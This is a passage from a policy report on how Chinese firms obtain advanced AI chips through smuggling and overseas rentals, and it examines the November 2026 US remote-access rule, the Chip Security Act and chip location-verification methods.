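These are ChinaTalk's medians, and they add up to about 2.8 million H100e. Smuggled chips make up a quarter of the computing power inside China. Replacing ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 smuggled H100e with Epoch AI's 660,000 raises the share to a third, and Epoch AI's full interval gives a range of 18 to 54 per cent. Smuggling could therefore be anything from a useful supplement to Chinese developers' largest domestic source of computing power. For 2024 alone, Grunewald and Fist estimated that smuggled chips supplied between 1 and 40 per cent of the training compute that China acquired, with a median of 10 per cent.

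The total of about 1.8 million H100e for chips inside China looks reasonable. A comment below ChinaTalk's article cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If officials measured this in 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 10 per cent of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 ended up in China, compared with 72 per cent in the United States. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) puts China's share at 18 per cent by number of chips, which is higher because many of its chips are weaker models.

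Epoch AI's data on who owns the world's chips cannot serve as another check on the 660,000 estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* explains that the data originally excluded smuggled chips, but its *Changelog* (2026) records that Epoch AI added its smuggling estimate on 30 April. China's share in the newer data therefore partly reflects that estimate and cannot independently support it.

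All these totals count chips that arrived, including any that have since broken down. They exclude computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, so Epoch AI's 660,000 does not include the 86,000 chips that Nvidia catalogued at Megaspeed's sites, even if Chinese customers used all of them. ChinaTalk's interval for rented computing power is 600,000 to 1.8 million H100e, with a median more than twice its figure for smuggling. Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips together probably supply almost half of China's AI computing power.

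## Renting chips abroad and checking customers

In October 2025, 32 racks of Nvidia servers went into a data centre in Jakarta for use by INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health. The servers held 2,304 Blackwell chips, a type that US rules kept out of China. The Wall Street Journal traced the deal the following month. Lawyers told the newspaper that the deal was legal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*.

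INF Tech could use the chips remotely from Shanghai, so nobody had to smuggle them into China. If ChinaTalk's estimates are right, rentals like this one matter more to Chinese companies than smuggling does.

### Who checked whom in Jakarta

Nvidia sold the chips in California to Aivres, the server maker linked to Inspur that also supplied Megaspeed. Aivres then sold the finished racks to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million, or some $43,000 a chip. Fortune (2026) describes Indosat as Indonesia's second-largest mobile telecoms company. Indosat bought the racks only after it had a customer, INF Tech, which the Journal's sources said Aivres had found. Representatives of Fudan University, where INF Tech's founder heads the AI institute, reportedly joined the negotiations, but INF Tech signed the contract.

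PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* reports that the servers arrived in China. This is probably a misreading, because shipping them there would have required a US licence, and the lawyers' opinion makes sense only if the servers stayed in Jakarta.

| Company | Part in the deal | What US export rules asked it to check in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Sold the chips to Aivres in California | Red flags only, because a domestic sale needs no export licence |
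| Aivres | Exported the racks to Indonesia | Whether Indosat was a restricted buyer, and any red flags |
| Indosat | Owned the servers and ran the site | No general duty to identify its tenant |
| INF Tech | Used the servers over a network | Nothing, unless the work had a prohibited military or weapons use |

Nvidia said its compliance team clears partners before they receive its products. Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, said American and Chinese customers face the same regulation in Indonesia. INF Tech said it does no military research and complies with US export controls. Aivres did not respond to the Journal. None of the three statements contradicts the others or the Journal's account.

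Unlike the Houston scheme, this deal apparently did not depend on lies about who would use the chips. Aivres knew the buyer and the tenant, and Indosat knew its own customer. Asking more questions would not have changed the outcome, because no rule required either company to refuse INF Tech. A former assistant secretary of commerce told the Journal that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let the government examine the customer. Without it, she said, the government was leaving companies to do their own due diligence.

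### Larger tenants and middlemen

INF Tech is a small tenant. Asia Times cites a New York Times finding that $5.6 billion of equipment that Aivres sent to Southeast Asia ultimately served Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Alibaba. That is 56 times the value of the Jakarta racks, but the total covers everything Aivres shipped there, so it does not show how much ByteDance or Alibaba rented.

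Some tenants kept their data off the network. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia chips in data centres there and take the models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report described by Fortune (2025). Malaysia's trade ministry said it was verifying the report. Carrying drives by air may simply be quicker than sending very large files, but it also prevents anyone monitoring the data centre's internet connection from spotting a large transfer from China.

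A tenant may also rent chips from a company that has no data centre of its own. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025) describes a fund that buys AI servers and leases them out. Its manager signed up customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia, then bought hundreds of Nvidia servers and put them in a data centre in Malaysia. Adam Ooi, a director at a Malaysian family office, invested $5 million in January 2025. He recalled being told to "move fast before the rules tighten up".

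With eight chips each, even 200 servers would hold 1,600 chips, not far below the number in Jakarta. But the fund owned the servers, another company ran the building, and investors such as Ooi supplied the money. An inspector who asked the building's operator for a list of its customers might have learned only the fund's name. If a customer sublets, yet another company is involved.

### Customer checks before November 2026

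American officials had been trying for years to extend know-your-customer (KYC) rules to cloud companies. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies, and foreign companies reselling their services, to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finalized the proposal when the administration changed a year later. The proposal would not have covered Indosat, which was renting out its own servers.

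BIS issued guidance in May 2025, when it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The guidance warned that a company providing computing power might need a licence if it knew that a customer would use that power to train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in China. It also listed warning signs for sellers to check for in data-centre customers. The warning did not cover ordinary commercial models, whatever their size, so INF Tech's statement that it does no military research had some legal importance.

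The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would give BIS explicit authority over remote use of controlled chips. The House passed one version in 2024 and another in January 2026. The bill's supporters evidently thought that existing law, written for exports of goods and technology, left doubt about whether BIS had this authority. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that BIS had long held that a company could let foreigners use software on an American server without exporting it, as long as they could not download it.

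BIS was stricter about possessing chips than about renting them. In 2026 it confirmed that its restrictions on Chinese-owned buyers abroad still applied, according to CM Trade Law (2026). A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore could not freely buy a server, but it could rent the same server from another company nearby.

### A licence for a company with an empty office

The January 2026 policy on H200 sales relies on the recipient in China to screen remote users. In November, The New York Times reported that the Commerce Department had cleared a Beijing company called New Matrix to assemble H200s into servers. The company had an empty office and ties to Wise Road, which is on a US blacklist (Times of AI's *NYT* (2026)). New Matrix was 17 months old. Its website listed no employees, vacancies or company history, and the newspaper found little evidence in China that it existed, according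 to AiSeek's *US approves New Matrix for H200 chips* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* mentions a second approved company, and reports empty offices, unknown addresses and ties to sanctioned military suppliers.

These accounts all repeat the Times's investigation, so they do not confirm it independently. The approval and the missing signs of business are reasonably well documented, but no account gives the number of chips, and an approval does not show that New Matrix received any. Few H200s had reached China by then. An empty office is also weaker evidence about a new company than about an established one, which should have left some trace of its work.

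Even so, the case weakens the argument that licences would solve the problem of careless sellers. Hao Global got past Lenovo, which had a sale to lose, despite having vacant offices in Texas, and New Matrix got past the government with vacant offices too. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, relays a report by The Information that Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department pushed staff to approve H200 exports, sometimes over other agencies' objections. If that is right, reviewers may have doubted some buyers and been overruled, much like the compliance staff at Supermicro.

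The screening condition is also poorly suited to New Matrix. A company that assembles servers normally sells them to another company, which decides which remote users to admit. BIS would need to know who that buyer is to judge whether the screening is any good.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

On 19 November 2026 BIS began to require licences for large-scale chip rentals to Chinese companies. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it applies at once while the public comments on it. The rule uses "SI", for "super intelligence", because an executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence". BIS's press release says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: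 "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

The rule applies to the chips themselves and does not treat computing power as an export. Anyone who exports advanced chips, re-exports them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that a data centre will use the chips to provide a "significant" amount of computing power to a restricted company. "Significant" means a total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12,000,000, added up over all the chips concerned.

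As elsewhere in US export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable. The rule covers what the seller knows at the time of the transaction, so a seller who honestly expects an Indonesian bank to use the chips does not break it if a Chinese tenant replaces the bank a year later. Under export law, a "transfer" includes a change in an item's user or purpose, even if the item does not move. Whoever makes that change, such as the data centre's owner or operator, must get a licence before providing that much computing power to a restricted company. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even if the company making the change had no part in the original sale.

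BIS decides which companies are restricted using the same headquarters and ultimate-parent test it uses for shipments, and it counts Hong Kong as part of China. The test covers INF Tech because the company is based in Shanghai, even though its founder is an American citizen. It would also cover a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, but not a startup whose Chinese founders had moved both its headquarters and its parent company to Singapore.

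The rule adds up a customer's chips across "linked data centers", so operators cannot avoid the threshold by dividing them between connected buildings. Linked data centers are sites on a network that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one. A foreign-made server containing covered American chips is not exempt even if most of its parts are foreign.

Data centres already serving restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue doing so. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". BIS will review applications case by case, so a Chinese tenant may be able to keep its servers. Commercial recommender systems, such as those choosing products for an online shop or posts for a social network, are exempt on the grounds that they do not pose the same threat.

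That exemption may be hard to apply. ByteDance and Alibaba, the two big tenants the Times identified, run some of the world's largest recommender systems and also develop leading AI models. A data centre could rent thousands of chips to ByteDance for recommending videos and have no easy way to tell if some were later used to train a language model. It would have to take ByteDance's word or inspect what the chips were running, which customers generally do not want.

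The rule separately requires a licence for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use the chips, because BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion there. American buyers are exempt if the exporter files reports, which Stan says are monthly. The exemption covers only this destination-based requirement, so an American cloud company could bring chips into Johor without a licence but would still need one to rent a large number of them to ByteDance.

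American data centres seem to fall outside the rule. A chip that Nvidia sells to a data centre in Virginia is not exported, and BIS describes the restrictions as applying to overseas data centres. A Chinese company might still rent chips in an American data centre, and the identity checks proposed in 2024 would have covered that case.

### How many chips make 12 million TPP

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Newer chips each do more work, so fewer are needed. The table uses the same conversion as Epoch AI's H100-equivalents.

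| Chip | TPP of one chip | Chips at the threshold | Eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | about 5,000 | 2,400 | 300 |
| H100 or H200 | about 15,800 | 760 | 95 |
| B200 | about 39,500 | 300 | 38 |

The chips in the Jakarta racks belong to the same generation as the B200. If their TPP is about the same, four racks would total 11.4 million and five would total 14.2 million, so Indosat could rent four to INF Tech without a licence, but not five. All 32 racks would total about 91 million, more than seven times the limit.

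Renting 760 H100s at the October 2026 rate of $2.74 an hour would cost about $18 million a year. Most universities and small companies rent far less than that, so they fall below the threshold. Customers below the threshold can still do serious work. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours on H800s, which do arithmetic as fast as H100s. The same training would take about five months on 760 H100s. The largest models of 2026 need far more computing time, and no developer could train one on 760 H100s in a useful time.

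Suppose a company in Shenzhen rents 500 H100s in Johor and 400 in Singapore from the same operator. The Johor chips have a combined TPP of 7.9 million and the Singapore chips 6.3 million, both below the threshold. If the operator runs the two sites as one system, they count as linked, and it needs a licence because the total is 14.2 million, but it doesn't need one if the sites are unconnected.

The definition depends on how the data centres are connected, which leaves a gap when the tenant connects them. A company could rent 700 H100s from each of three unrelated operators, 2,100 in all, and every operator would be below the limit. Training one model across three distant sites is slow and awkward, but running a finished model on them is easy because each site can serve different users. The tenant could also link the sites with its own software, and they might then meet the definition, but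 none of the operators would know about the others.

BIS will also have to decide whether the limit applies to each customer separately or to all of an operator's customers combined. The rule's introduction refers to computing power provided to "an entity" with its headquarters in a restricted country, while Morrison Foerster describes the total provided to "companies". An operator with ten Chinese customers, each renting 100 H100s, is well below the limit if they are counted separately and above it if they are counted together. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the threshold and how it is calculated by the 19 January 2027 deadline.

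### The government's case and the objections

The case for the rule is that a licence requirement on shipments achieves much less if the company it is meant to stop can use the same chips remotely. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argues that access to this much computing power can support models for weapons development, cyber espionage and disinformation, wherever the chips are. It describes the rule as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the rule as closing loopholes that China had used for years.

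One argument for leaving rentals unrestricted is that an operator can cut off a tenant in an afternoon, while nobody outside China can switch off a smuggled server. A ban on large rentals may push some tenants towards smugglers or Chinese chips, where the United States has less influence. Asking prices for B300 servers in China rose again after the rule took effect, but they had been climbing for months, so this is only slight evidence that tenants were switching. The argument justifies unrestricted rentals only if someone is ready to cut tenants off, and until November no rule gave operators a reason to do so.

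Politics also affected the rule. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) carried a Reuters report that the Commerce Department was rushing to appear tough after accusations that it had ignored smuggling. The department published the rule as President Trump left for a meeting with Xi Jinping. The government might trade the rule away or enforce it selectively, which makes it hard for data centre operators to plan.

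Southeast Asia will bear much of the cost. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Mustaffa's *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026) puts data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026 alone at 123.5 billion ringgit and reports that investors and lenders are reassessing the risks. Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister of Malaysia, expects less demand for AI computing in both existing and new data centres, according to Park Ji-eun's Korean news report *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준* (2026). Much of the investment in these totals is for American companies and ordinary cloud services, so the amount that depends on Chinese tenants is smaller, probably much smaller.

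The exemption for American buyers adds to the local grievance. A Malaysian cloud company with no Chinese customers must now wait for a licence to buy chips that an American competitor in Malaysia can import without one. BIS can argue that it can reach an American parent company more easily, but Hao Global and Janford Realtor, both named in chip-smuggling cases, were also American companies.

Operators will also struggle to work out who owns their customers. Accounts of Aivres differ even after two newspaper investigations. The New York Times describes it as Inspur's American subsidiary, while the Journal found that Inspur owned a third of its parent company. If the Journal is right, Inspur may not be the ultimate parent. Indosat's ownership is also complicated. The company came out of a 2022 merger between a company controlled by Ooredoo, of Qatar, and the Asian telecoms business of Hutchison,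 a Hong Kong conglomerate. Ooredoo calls Indosat its affiliate, and if Ooredoo is the ultimate parent, Indosat is not a restricted company. An operator renting chips to a similar joint venture would need legal advice to identify the parent.

BIS expects operators to investigate "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by people in restricted countries, which goes further than the headquarters test. An operator could find that Chinese investors own 40 per cent of a Singapore customer and still need no licence. It would presumably have to ask more questions, but would not know how many are enough.

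Operators may worry most about the dispute over past rentals, because companies built data centres relying on BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions. The new rule's introduction, however, calls the change "a logical extension of existing controls" and notes that exporters already needed a licence to send advanced chips abroad "for" companies with a Chinese headquarters. If "for" covers servers that an Indonesian company buys after signing up a Chinese tenant, the INF Tech deal might have needed a licence from the start. If it covers only companies that receive the chips, the Journal's lawyers were right.

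The operators seem to have the better argument about ordinary rentals, because BIS published its opinions and left them in place for years. Their argument is weaker where the tenant chose the machines, paid for them in advance and would use all of them, as may have happened at Megaspeed. The 90-day deadline makes the question urgent. To apply for a licence, an operator must describe its existing service to the agency that might call it a violation, so some may prefer to end the contract quietly.

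Enforcement abroad will depend mainly on BIS's control over future chip supplies. BIS cannot fine a Malaysian company that rents out chips as easily as it can fine a company in Texas, but it can stop the Malaysian company's next shipment or put it on the Entity List. This is a powerful threat to a company that is still growing, but a weaker one to a company that already has all the chips it wants and expects them to last five years.

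BIS also threatens import restrictions and further licence requirements against countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia said within days that its data centres must comply with the American rules. It had already announced that it was considering its own law to supervise data centres and the use of advanced chips. Singapore's government said it does not condone companies that use their association with the country to get around other countries' laws (Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). Neither statement commits officials to examining a cloud company's customer list. A Malaysian law might require them to do so, and Malaysian inspectors would have powers in Johor that BIS lacks.

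### A reseller between operator and user

The rule covers "direct or indirect access", so it still applies when a Chinese company rents through a middleman. But the companies involved might not apply for the licence. Suppose a Malaysian cloud company owns 1,500 H100s in a rented building in Johor and leases them all to a Singaporean reseller with no Chinese parent. The reseller then rents 900 of them to a company in Shanghai.

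| Company | What its own records show |
|---|---|
| Landlord | A Malaysian tenant and its electricity use |
| Cloud company | One customer in Singapore, renting 1,500 H100s (23.7 million TPP) |
| Reseller | A customer in Shanghai with 900 H100s (14.2 million TPP), and several others |

The Shanghai company's share is above the threshold, so someone needs a licence. The reseller has the knowledge, and it may well count as a party making the transfer. But it owns no chips and may have few assets, so if BIS bars it from buying American technology, its owners can register another company. The cloud company has much more to lose, but BIS can do little to it unless it knew or deliberately avoided finding out.

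A cautious cloud company would ask a reseller to name its customers. If the reseller lies, the cloud company has a signed statement to show BIS but no better idea of who is using its chips. Supermicro's compliance staff were in the same position with forged leases. Connection records might show traffic from China, but the user can route its traffic through another country or bring its data on hard drives. The reseller's finances are probably more revealing. A new company that leases 1,500 H100s at $2.74 an hour each owes $36 million a year, and the cloud company could ask which customer contracts will cover that.

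A cloud company's contract can require a reseller to name every user renting more than a set number of chips, pass the same duty on to anyone who rents from it, report changes and let an auditor check its accounts. That number should be well below 760 H100s, or a user could rent just under it from several resellers at the same site. If BIS counts all Chinese users together, the cloud company would also need the names of the small ones.

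Resellers have a legitimate reason to resist disclosing their customers to cloud companies. Those customers are their main asset, and a cloud company that knows who they are can offer them the same chips for less. An outside auditor could hold the customer list and tell the cloud company only whether it needs a licence. Someone would have to pay the auditor, who would still have to work out who ultimately controls customers such as a Singapore company whose shareholder lives in Shanghai.

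## Tracking chips by location

Location verification measures roughly where a chip is after the sale, while customer checks rely on what customers tell the seller. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, as saying that BIS has no reliable way of knowing where chips end up after the first export. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, is meant to give BIS a way to find out.

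### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. His version would have required covered chips to have built-in location verification within 180 days, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version in March 2026, and The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025) records the vote as 42 to 0.

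The committee's version is looser. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a reader with no legal training, quotes its main provisions. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after the bill becomes law to require a "chip security mechanism" for any covered chip exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism must make it possible to reliably verify whether the chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern". If Congress passes the bill in December 2026, the requirement could start as late as December 2027.

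The bill might not put trackers in chips, although people often describe it that way. The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or something physical, and "periodic on-site audits" at the buyer's approved site would count. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, company attestations or location signals from the chip. The Commerce Department decides which are acceptable, so a maker might be able to comply without changing its chips. Rehman objects that "periodic" does not mean unannounced, which is a good point because Supermicro's customer allegedly set out non-working replicas for inspectors.

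The bill also limits the department to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment". Read literally, this wording would prevent the department from using the provision to require a better method invented in 2028. The 2025 version dealt with this by adding a second stage, in which the Commerce Department would assess further measures within a year, including protection against tampering and "workload verification" (checking what a chip is computing). It could then require them within two years of the assessment.

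The 2025 version would also require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Exporters would have to report only if they had such evidence, and regular location checks would make it much harder for them to remain ignorant.

The Chip Security Act was not yet law in early December 2026. Its supporters were trying to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress nearly always passes. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that a package of amendments to the Senate's defence bill would include the Act and two other chip bills. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reported that by mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate's had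 got no further than the Armed Services Committee.

Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Two days later, McGuire wrote that Congress would probably pass three export-control measures by the end of the year. In remarks his office released on 6 December, Senator Jim Banks was still urging the Senate to act, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). Lawmakers were still negotiating the final wording, which may differ from the committee's.

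### How response times limit where a chip can be

Suppose a cloud company has declared that a B200 is in Johor, and BIS wants to check. The chip holds a secret cryptographic key. A trusted "landmark" server in Singapore, at an address BIS knows, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which should be impossible to produce without that chip's key. The number is new each time, so nobody can reuse an old reply.

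Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, and no signal is faster. If a chip's reply reaches the server 10 milliseconds after the server sent its message, the signal travelled at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 km. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, which reduces the limit to about 1,000 km. The larger limit is safer to use because part of the route might be a radio link, which is faster than fibre. The chip is usually much closer than either limit, since cables rarely run straight and every machine along the route adds some delay.

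| Route | Straight-line distance | Shortest possible round trip at the speed of light | Shortest possible round trip in fibre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore to Shenzhen | 2,600 km | 17 ms | 26 ms |
| Singapore to Hainan, the nearest Chinese province | 2,000 km | 13 ms | 20 ms |
| Hanoi to Nanning, in southern China | 330 km | 2.2 ms | 3.3 ms |

A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore rules out every data centre in mainland China and Hainan. It does not prove the chip is in Johor, because Jakarta and Bangkok are also within 1,500 km of Singapore. A slow reply proves very little, since a chip that takes 30 milliseconds to reply could be in Shenzhen or in Johor behind a congested network. BIS would repeat the test and keep the fastest reply, because congestion can only add time.

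Servers in several cities narrow the area further, because the chip must be within range of all of them. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. An extra 20 miles adds only a fifth of a millisecond to a round trip at the speed of light. The method cannot reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart, and even when it locates a chip correctly, it does not identify who is using the chip remotely.

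Checking a chip's location by timing its reply to a server works much better in Malaysia than in Vietnam, which borders China. A server in Hanoi would need a reply within 2.2 milliseconds to rule out the chip being in Nanning, China, and delays from the network equipment and the chip's own server could easily use up most of that time.

An owner can make a chip look further away by delaying its reply, but cannot speed the reply up. To make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Johor, someone would need a machine near Singapore that could reply with the chip's key. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access might be able to extract a key. They propose recognising each chip by features of its hardware instead. Their method achieved up to 100 per cent accuracy in small-scale tests, but a system covering millions of chips would be a much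 harder test.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, is the most thorough assessment of the options. It looked for methods that are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and concluded that only response-time checks and physical inspections qualify. In its simulations of more than 10 million scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than response-time checks, according to Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* The study expects the checks to produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, but warns that their shortcomings have received too little attention.

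### Satellites and mobile networks

Satellite positioning is the obvious alternative. It has worked outdoors for decades, but its signals are too weak to get through data centre walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. An aerial on the roof would pick up the signals, but the owner would control the cable from it to the chip and could send fake signals through it.

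In November 2026 Rajaraman and colleagues, engineers at Texas A&M University, proposed using mobile networks instead. In their design, 5G CATS, the maker packages the processor together with a 5G radio, a cryptographic engine and a switch that can halt the chip. A licensed carrier, not the chip's owner, runs a private 5G cell at each approved site. The regulator's server sends challenges through that cell at random times. The chip's encrypted reply includes the identity of its cell, which the server compares with the carrier's records. If the reply is correct and fast enough, the server grants a "lease", a short-lived permission to compute. When the lease expires, the chip stops until it passes another check.

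The radio is inside the package because replies that go through the server's operating system and network card pick up unpredictable delays. The regulator has to allow enough time for the slowest legitimate replies, and a smuggler can use that allowance to relay signals from elsewhere. A smuggler with a chip in Nanning, for instance, could send its signals over fibre to an approved cell in Hanoi, adding one millisecond to the round trip for every 100 km of fibre.

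In the simulations of the private cell, the fastest honest reply took 3.1 milliseconds and the cut-off was 5.7. The gap of 2.6 milliseconds could hide about 260 km of extra fibre. The system rejected 1 per cent of replies sent over 50 km of extra fibre, 27 per cent at 150 km and all of them at 300 km or more. With ordinary 5G, the gap was 39 milliseconds, enough to hide about 3,900 km, which is further than Shenzhen is from Singapore.

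The system also considers each chip's record over many checks. An honest chip should miss about one check in 1,000, so the system flags any chip that misses at least nine of its last 1,000. In the simulated results, this rule flagged all 20 chips at 100 km, 14 of 20 at 50 km, and none of the 20 honest chips. An earlier design that used power lines would have permanently disabled a chip after one failure, a rule that would have shut down 11 of the 20 honest chips.

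The team built no hardware. Each simulated cell had one chip, 300 metres from the base station, with a clear line of sight and no other traffic, whereas a real cell might have to check thousands of chips. The simulation left out the comparison with the carrier's records and two of the radio features that the design depends on. It is also unclear how a regulator could set the cut-off for a cell without interference from the chips' owner.

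Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop enforcement features in hardware, plus another four years before enough chips have them. Even if work started now and everything succeeded, enough chips would not have them until between 2032 and 2034. The Chip Security Act could hardly require 5G CATS in the meantime, because it would not be feasible on the date of enactment.

### Nvidia's software and hidden trackers

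On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software, which is already in use, lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It is free, and Nvidia has also promoted it as a way to monitor the health of chips, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026).

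Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, but customs records suggest that Megaspeed alone imported about 136,000. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia has not announced when the installation requirement will start, which models it will cover or what happens to a company that refuses. The requirement also leaves out American cloud companies and buyers that are not cloud companies, so a company like Hao Global would not have had to install Fleet Intelligence.

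The bigger weakness is that the owner runs the software that sends the reports, and Rajaraman and colleagues note that an operator can disable or remove it. Having the chip sign its reports makes false data harder to produce, but the operator can still stop sending them. Fleet Intelligence is therefore most useful for letting honest customers prove quickly that their chips are in the right place. It would also help if Nvidia refused to sell more chips to anyone whose reports stopped.

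US authorities have also secretly put tracking devices in chip shipments, according to two people cited in Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*. They do this only for selected shipments they are already investigating. Unlike 5G CATS, these trackers are in use, but no public figures show how many chips they have helped to find.

A hidden tracker can follow goods in transit, when the other methods are nearly useless. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, warns that response-time checks give little visibility during shipping and storage. A boxed server is switched off, so its chips cannot respond to the checks. But a tracker follows only the thing it is attached to, which may not be the chip, and agents have to suspect a shipment before they can hide a tracker in it.

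### What happens when a chip changes hands

Any tracking requirement will face a large stock of existing chips that were not designed for it. The signed reports that Fleet Intelligence relies on work only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, according to a Tech Times report cited by Voltgrid News. That leaves out the A100, H100 and H200. Location checks might still be possible on the H100, since another Nvidia service mentioned by Rajaraman and colleagues can verify its firmware, though not its location. Even if Nvidia added such checks, the chip's owner would have to install the update, which a smuggler would not do.

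The committee's version of the bill seems to cover used as well as new chips, because it applies to any covered chip exported or transferred abroad. A German company selling old A100s to a buyer in Poland in 2028 might need a security mechanism for chips that cannot support an electronic one. It would presumably have to arrange inspections, which could cost more than a small lot is worth. A sale between two Americans would not require a security mechanism.

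Nvidia can make a cloud company run Fleet Intelligence by refusing to sell it chips otherwise. Nvidia has much less influence over someone who buys the same chips second-hand, has no contract with Nvidia and may never want one. It could withhold repairs or software updates from unregistered owners. But buyers of restricted chips in China already do without Nvidia's support, so the threat would mostly affect honest owners of used chips, such as universities.

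Chips that do not respond are a harder problem. Such a chip may be in China, or it may be broken, in storage or on a network kept off the internet for security. At the failure rate of about 9 per cent a year that McNulty gives for data-centre chips, 100,000 chips would produce about 170 failures a week. Investigators could not visit every site, but they could look for patterns, since 500 chips from one customer that stop responding on the same day are much more suspicious than 500 that do so over a year. A patient smuggler could avoid creating such a pattern by leaving new chips in their boxes from the start, and Jensen Huang told the Senate that chips often stay boxed for weeks or months after delivery.

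If the key is in the processor, it still identifies the chip after a repairer in Shenzhen moves the processor to another board. But if the processor is dead and the repairer wants only the memory, the chip will never reply again. Unless somebody reports that it was scrapped, its entry will look the same as that of a smuggled chip kept offline.

A location check also needs an expected location to compare with the result. If a disposal firm buys an H100 in Singapore and lawfully resells it in Japan, and nobody updates the record, the check will correctly place the chip in Japan while the record still lists Singapore. Investigators will then contact the company that sold the chip to the disposal firm. CSET recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however often it changes hands. That could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. Owners would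 still have to report their sales, so this depends on some kind of ownership register.

A working version of 5G CATS would put much more pressure on new owners because unapproved chips would stop computing, making smuggled chips nearly worthless. It would also shrink the lawful resale market, because a used chip would be worthless to any small buyer that could not get a carrier to run a private 5G cell in its building.

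### Objections from industry, China and chip owners

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, recalled Nvidia's own staff telling him "yeah, of course we can do this", in an interview with MIT Technology Review retold by Newsroom America. The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm his account. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence is better evidence that tracking is feasible, because it shows that the company can already collect location data from more than 100,000 chips. The requirements are still untested in one respect, since nobody has tried response-time checks on a large scale against smugglers trying to beat them.

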